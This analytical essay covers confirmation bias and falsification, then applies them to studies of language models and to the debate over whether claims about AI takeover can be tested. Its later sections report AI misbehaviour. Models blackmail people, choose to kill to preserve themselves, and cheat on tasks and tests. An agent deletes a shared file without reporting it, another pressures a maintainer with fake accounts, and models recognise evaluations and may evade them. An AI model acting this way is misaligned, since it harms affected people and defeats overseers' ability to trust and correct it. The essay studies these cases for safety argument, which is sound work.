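Psychologists had already worked this out in detail. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, distinguished positive tests from negative tests. A positive test tries a case that your guess says will have the property you are interested in, and a negative test tries a case that your guess says will lack it. Wason's students mostly made positive tests. Whether a positive test can refute a guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose your guess is "increasing by two":

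| True rule | Your guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | too narrow | none | 2-4-7 |
| Three even numbers | overlapping | 1-3-5 | 4-6-2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1-3-5 | none |

The top row shows Wason's game. In the case shown in the bottom row, someone who made only negative tests would be as unable to discover their mistake as Wason's students were. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer that thinks television is the way to advertise a product. If any visual advertising would work, the company can discover its mistake only by trying something other than television. If only prime-time television works, it has to try television at other hours.

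People usually don't know which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the property is. Let p be the share of all cases that have it, and suppose the guess picks out about the same share, though not exactly the same cases. Then:

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − p)/p

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, so p is 0.1, and you guess which 100 they are. If 45 of the 900 people you think are healthy are ill, checking one of those 900 at random (a negative test) has a 5% chance of refuting your guess. You have then found only 55 of the 100 ill people, so the other 45 you picked are healthy, and checking one of the people you picked (a positive test) has a 45% chance of refuting it. The positive test is more likely to refute your guess because the 45 healthy people you picked are in a group of 100, while the 45 ill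 people you missed are in a group of 900.

The result favours positive tests whenever p is below one half and the guess is about the right size. Klayman and Ha argue that both conditions usually hold, because people mostly try to explain uncommon things and wouldn't take a guess seriously if they thought it covered far too much or too little. The first claim seems right, but the second is less certain, since people can badly misjudge the size of their guess without knowing it, as Wason's students did. His rule covers only about a sixth of all sets of three numbers, but their guess, "increasing by two", covers far fewer.

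The harm each mistake would do matters too. An employer who worries most about hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who looked good. A doctor dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about the patients who seemed healthy.

A person can try to refute a theory without choosing cases they expect to fail. Popper recommended the tests most likely to prove a theory wrong, and those may well be positive tests. The 1919 eclipse expeditions, for example, ran a positive test of Einstein's theory by photographing stars whose light it predicted would bend.

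In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues published an experiment that kept Wason's rule but changed the answers. Instead of saying "yes" or "no", the experimenter called any three increasing numbers DAX and all other sets MED. Many more people found the rule, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and made positive tests of both. Someone who tried 2-4-7 as an example of MED and heard "DAX" had refuted a guess without meaning to.

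In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie concludes that psychologists overstated their early claims about confirmation bias. In his view, positive testing is inefficient at worst, and it makes people overconfident only if they misinterpret the results. Wason's students went wrong because they didn't notice that their tests could never reveal a rule broader than their guess.

McKenzie illustrates such a misjudgement with an imaginary planet that has equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos. Hula hoops are worn by 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos. You suspect that a creature is a Glom and ask whether it wears a hula hoop. By Bayes's theorem, "no" should raise your confidence from 50% to 64%, while "yes" should lower it to 17%. In an experiment with the same percentages, people who got the favourable answer reported 62%, which is about right. Those who got the unfavourable answer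 reported 27%, so they lowered their confidence too little. They had asked a good question but interpreted the answer with a bias towards their guess.

### Language models play the game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's game in *Failing to Falsify* (April 2026). Each game started with three whole numbers that fitted a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". The starting numbers also fitted three other plausible rules. The model stated its guess, tried three numbers, was told whether they fitted, and repeated this up to 45 times. Each model played 80 games.

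The researchers' total of eleven models counts three Qwen3 models (8B, 14B and 32B) twice, once with and once without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B ran without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B ran with it. With plain instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3 8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini. All eleven made more positive than negative tests.

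The researchers then tried two sets of instructions that had helped people. One told the model to pick a feature of its last three numbers and try numbers with the opposite feature. The other was the DAX and MED version. Jhaveri and colleagues report that success rose from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures cover only the runs with reasoning. The table gives the averages for runs with and without reasoning.

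| Average success | Plain instructions | Think in opposites | DAX and MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five runs without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Reasoning improved the models' success without making them more critical. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% with reasoning turned on, but its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The gain presumably came from better guesses or better use of the answers. When the researchers also prompted the model to think in opposites, its success rate rose to 61% and the ratio to 0.54.

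Yudkowsky thought that advice alone would not cure people of the habit. Advice did help these models, at least when they could reason, and training made part of the benefit last. The researchers trained the smallest Qwen3 on tests it had produced while thinking in opposites. It then did better at the number game without the instruction, and at another puzzle, about which objects switch on a machine. It also got better at correcting its mathematics. Given five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a hard 2025 competition, compared with 33% before training. The gain for Qwen3-32B was too small to distinguish from chance.

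Jhaveri and colleagues mention Klayman and Ha's objection but did not check how each guess related to the true rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) made that check, using words instead of numbers, partly because Wason's game is probably in the models' training data. A model might be given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden category is animals. Its first guess would tend to be too narrow, and only a negative test, such as three insects, could show that.

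Each of twelve models played 100 of these games, with up to 20 turns per game. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75%. GPT-OSS-120B solved 68%, GLM-5 58%, DeepSeek-V3.1 41% and GPT-5-Nano 12%. Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning.

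That correlation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built the games to require negative tests. It doesn't show that models should always prefer them. The turn-by-turn records are more useful because they show how often a test refuted the current guess. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, at 59% of its tests, but GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games even though only 50% of its tests refuted its guess. Models also failed because they guessed the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about the words themselves, for example that they all began with the same letter. A model can refute many guesses of this kind without getting closer to a rule such as "animals".

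Stronger models have appeared since these two studies, but not all of them are less biased. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) suggested a hypothesis to agents that could search for evidence and measured how much it swayed them. The effect was about zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, but more than 40 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The task differed from Wason's, so the scores don't show how these models would do at his game.

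### Evidence the agents already had

In realistic research tasks, choosing the wrong test may be a smaller problem than failing to use the results. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined 6,596 experiments that AI agents ran while trying to diagnose a fault. Only 24.1% of the experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% expected from choosing at random. But the agents ran so many experiments that nearly every session produced evidence that could distinguish them. The agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing this evidence, yet hardly used it in their diagnosis.

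The agents' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agents revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26% of the records and never changed a belief in 71%. Some of those unchanged beliefs may have been right, so we can't count all of the 71% as dogmatism.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) comes closer to isolating biased reading, because the researchers changed the evidence themselves. When they removed the biological data that supported the expected answer, agents running on Claude noticed the loss, but mostly gave the same answer and still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents often kept their answer even when the data were reversed. McKenzie points out that keeping an answer can be reasonable, since someone told that the Earth is cone-shaped should doubt the report.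 A biologist might likewise distrust data that contradict well-established facts. But most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned that the data disagreed with it.

The behaviour most like Adler's appears in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which asked agents to work out simple equations by changing the variables and watching the result. The agents often changed several variables at once, which made it hard to tell which change had caused the result. They also tended to settle on an early guess and interpret new results as supporting it. Like human learners, they did better when the researchers guided them through forming and testing a hypothesis.

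## Whether claims about AI risk can be tested

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone uses anything like present techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. They think training gives an AI drives that nobody intended and that resemble helpfulness only under ordinary conditions. They argue that an AI powerful enough to pursue those drives freely would kill us as a side effect.

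In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to predict something about earlier systems. If it predicts only what future superintelligence will do, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of ad hoc rescue. According to the paper, the two men foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, but kept saying that their theory fitted the new facts.

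The three critics founded Mechanize, which sells leading AI labs simulated workplaces for training their models. The company ultimately aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, so it would lose a great deal if governments took the book's advice. In a forum discussion of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one of the critics conceded that he stood to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky did, but said he had argued for them since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky's salary, which he put at $600,000 a year, depends on donors who fear AI. Both sides have a reason to be biased, but readers can check their arguments without knowing their motives.

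Barnett and colleagues charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, but they also say it would "most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which they say rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. If it doesn't, the good behaviour of today's models can't refute it. The critics could answer that the natural version failed and that Yudkowsky and Soares retreated to a version that can't be refuted, as Popper said Marx's followers did. But to show a retreat, they would need to put an old statement next to a later one that conflicts with it, and their essay doesn't do this.

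### Predicting the end but not the way there

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can safely predict losing. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls an aspect of the future an "easy call" when almost all paths lead to it. The page sketches three paths. Researchers might find a breakthrough in how AIs learn. Progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually without a breakthrough, with things "mostly fine, until on some Tuesday" AIs become able to push humanity aside.

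The principle is sound, but chess is an easy case for it. We know a strong chess program will beat a person because people have lost thousands of games to such programs, and we know the program plays to win. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, and the main dispute is over what a superintelligence would try to do.

Critics also reply that anyone who can predict an endpoint should be able to predict at least some of what happens on the way. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear next month. Scientists who can forecast the climate for 2100 can also forecast it for 2050, although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. The website's three paths differ on almost everything people would see before the end, so none of them would refute the theory if it happened.

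Defenders reasonably explain the missing signs by arguing that an AI that wanted power and understood its position would behave well until it could win. In a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay on LessWrong, S.K. points out that no known model could survive without human help or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying now. The absence of takeover attempts so far is therefore weak evidence of safety. But this explanation also removes one of the few observations that could have counted against the theory, so Yudkowsky and Soares's great confidence must come from something else.

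Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes mostly from their account of how training shapes an AI's drives, which people can study today. A review in Lawfare divides the thesis into three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals we want, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Researchers can work on the first question with current models, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the answers will carry over to superintelligence.

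### Who has to prove what

A claim that is hard to check may still be true. If nothing we can observe today bears on whether superintelligence will kill everyone, then nothing bears on whether it will spare us either, so the difficulty of testing doesn't favor either answer. It is a reason not to be very sure of either one, which makes it a fair objection to the book, since the book presents its prediction as nearly certain.

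The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who forget this. He means someone who meets three conditions:

- They are moderately familiar with Popper's theory of science.
- They are fond of the kind of asymmetry found in the example of the white swans.
- Whenever they prefer one of two competing hypotheses, they gladly claim some asymmetry that puts all or nearly all of the burden of proof on the other. Until somebody proves the other one conclusively, they insist that we can take theirs for granted.

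Häggström's example concerned whether people could build superintelligence by 2100, not whether it would be dangerous. Two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, treated the claim that they can't as one that only an actual superintelligence could refute, just as only a swan of another color could refute "all swans are white". They dismissed all other evidence as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström thought this was as arbitrary as it would be to insist that superintelligence is coming unless somebody proves that an obstacle makes it impossible. When Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole, Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

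Barnett and colleagues nearly meet the third condition when they say that hidden malicious motives are implausible because we have no specific evidence of them. But they also offer evidence for their view, so the label fits them only partly. They argue that training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, whereas evolution could shape human brains only through genes. They also argue that developers have made each generation of models more obedient by finding faults and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue much like Häggström's imagined opponent when they say that most goals an AI might have would end badly for us, which leaves optimists to prove that training will find one of the exceptions.

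The optimists must also say what their view rules out. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and correcting them. If only a disaster nobody can correct could refute this prediction, it is no easier to test than the book's thesis. A testable version would rule out something that could be observed earlier, such as a serious fault that persists over many releases even though developers know about it and try to fix it.

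### The form of the claim

Much of the disagreement over whether claims about AI risk can be tested comes from mixing claims of different logical forms. Some claims can be refuted but never proved, such as "all swans are white", while others can be proved but never refuted, such as "there is a black swan".

| Claim | What would refute it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | Somebody builds it and people survive | Nothing that anyone could report |
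| This model never cheats | One run in which it cheats | Nothing |
| Some model will try to seize power | Nothing | One attempt |
| Some model will try to seize power before 2030 | No attempt by the end of 2029 | One attempt before then |

The book's claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it rules out a world that contains both superintelligence and living people. But testing it could kill everyone. If the claim is true, nobody will be around to record the result, so people can only ever find it refuted or still untested. The claim also needs a time limit, because without one its defenders could tell people who had lived alongside a superintelligence for ten years that the end had not come yet. *Book Review* agrees with the claim but would add "probably" before "dies", and with that word even survival would not contradict it.

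Assurances of safety often have the form in the second row, which makes them easy to refute. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set limits and counted breaking those limits as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* quotes the institute as saying that every model it had tested for this attempted to cheat. This refutes any claim that one of those models never tries to cheat, but it doesn't show how often they cheat or how much harm they would do.

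The pessimist has the advantage in the third row, because no amount of good behaviour can refute a prediction with no date. Adding a date makes the prediction refutable, provided people would notice an attempt.

### Alien drives or human ones

The two sides have looked at the same misbehaviour and drawn opposite conclusions. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six cases:

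- An early version of Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic made up.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users extravagantly after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

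Yudkowsky and Soares say the list is exactly what their "alien drives" theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person.

Neither side says clearly what behaviour would contradict its view. Blackmail by a model can seem human because people do it, or alien because the developers never intended it. Similarly, in Popper's example, a Freudian and an Adlerian could both explain the man who drowned a child. If "alien" means that a model's drives only mostly coincide with helpfulness, as the website puts it, the theory rules out a model that stays helpful even in strange and stressful conditions. The "human" view should rule out behaviour with no recognisable human motive.

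On that reading, the website's odder examples are better evidence than its main list. Language models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish, and a Claude model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them from threats. S.K. adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post about it on Reddit. These cases are hard to explain on the human reading. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the alien premise, because models first learn from vast amounts of human writing and so plausibly acquire human concepts such as honesty early on.

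The label may also matter less than both sides suppose. The same essay points out that alien motives are less of a problem if developers aim for an AI that follows instructions safely instead of one that pursues its own long-term goals. A participant in the forum discussion noted that a human with superhuman powers and selfish aims would also be dangerous.

Cheating makes a better test case, because Barnett and colleagues also count it among the most plausible risks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.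 In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

These results fit poorly with the strong version of either view. Google would probably not have released a model that cheats in most runs if it were easy to make AIs behave, and two companies would be unlikely to take all seven of the lowest places if training had no predictable effect on an AI's drives. AISI also concluded from its tests that training methods substantially shape cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Barnett and colleagues say that you get what you train for, and in a sense the models that cheat support this, since their developers rewarded high scores and got models that pursue them. But the developers wanted the work done properly, and Yudkowsky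 and Soares warned of this gap between what developers think they are asking for and what they actually train.

Both sides can explain the figures, and neither wrote down a prediction beforehand. A steady fall in cheating over successive models would support the optimists' view more strongly. AISI ran its exercises 475 times with each model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and differences that small could easily be chance. The much lower rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Gray Swan's tasks, which are different, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

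A better experiment would put a model with a low cheating rate into situations unlike its training. The rate should stay low if developers have fixed the fault, but rise if they have only trained the model to behave in familiar conditions, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The experiment works only if the model doesn't realise it is being tested. InternetUA (2026) mentions a related finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

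### When a model knows it is being tested

*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) described one case, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

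Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or dangerous. A trustworthy model passes a test 99% of the time. A dangerous one always passes if it recognises the test, and otherwise passes half the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is trustworthy to about 66% if a dangerous model wouldn't recognise the test, but leaves it at about 50% if it would.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Probability that the model is trustworthy if it passes | If it fails |
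|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 2% |
| 50% | 57% | 4% |
| 90% | 51% | 17% |

In the last row, a pass raises your confidence by only one percentage point, while a failure lowers it by 33. Passing is weak evidence here because a dangerous model would nearly always pass too. Many passes could still add up to strong evidence if each test had an independent chance of fooling the model. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so a hundred similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

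This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's friendly talk is "just not very much evidence", since developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would turn a colleague's home-made cookies into a plot to poison the office. But we trust the colleague because we have long experience with people and nobody trained him to appear kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares go too far, though, when they say that the usefulness of most AIs most of the time is "not in tension" with their theory. They treat the six cases of misbehaviour as support for the theory, so by Yudkowsky's own rule about expected evidence, good behaviour in the same situations must count against it a little, even if it doesn't contradict it. Every pass in the table produces some gain, however small.

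### Forecasts with a date

It is easier to hold someone to a forecast that has a date. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, gave one at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

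The deadline is therefore November 2029, but "high risk" has no number and "takeover" could mean several things. Suppose Christiano means 50% and a sceptic says 1%. If the date passes without a takeover, the result favours the sceptic by about two to one, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and Christiano gave it 50%. If Christiano means only 20%, the ratio is less than five to four. A takeover would favour Christiano by fifty to one in the first case and twenty to one in the second, though people might then be unable to report the result. If there is no takeover by the deadline, people should worry less, but that would not show that he was wrong to warn them. The result would count for even less if AI had stopped improving in the meantime, since he would then have been wrong about the pace of progress and perhaps not about the danger.

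His reason for the warning is easier to test than the warning, because it has consequences that can be checked before 2029. The evidence would favour him if more capable models cheated more often in situations they took to be real, if cheating came back whenever developers changed the task, or if agents in ordinary use increasingly disabled the systems that monitor them. It would count against him if models became much more capable while cheating fell towards zero, including in tests they couldn't tell from real work.

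People are committed to accepting the results only if they have agreed beforehand on the tests, the rates that would count and who will judge. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes them better suited to this than public ones. Bets can also help. A participant in the forum discussion said he had bet at eight to one that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, would turn out less accurate than its author's previous forecast. He and another participant discussed betting against each other but didn't settle on terms.

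Barnett and colleagues could make the same kind of commitment. They expect developers to keep finding and fixing faults, so they could name a rate of cheating in 2029 that would make them doubt that expectation.
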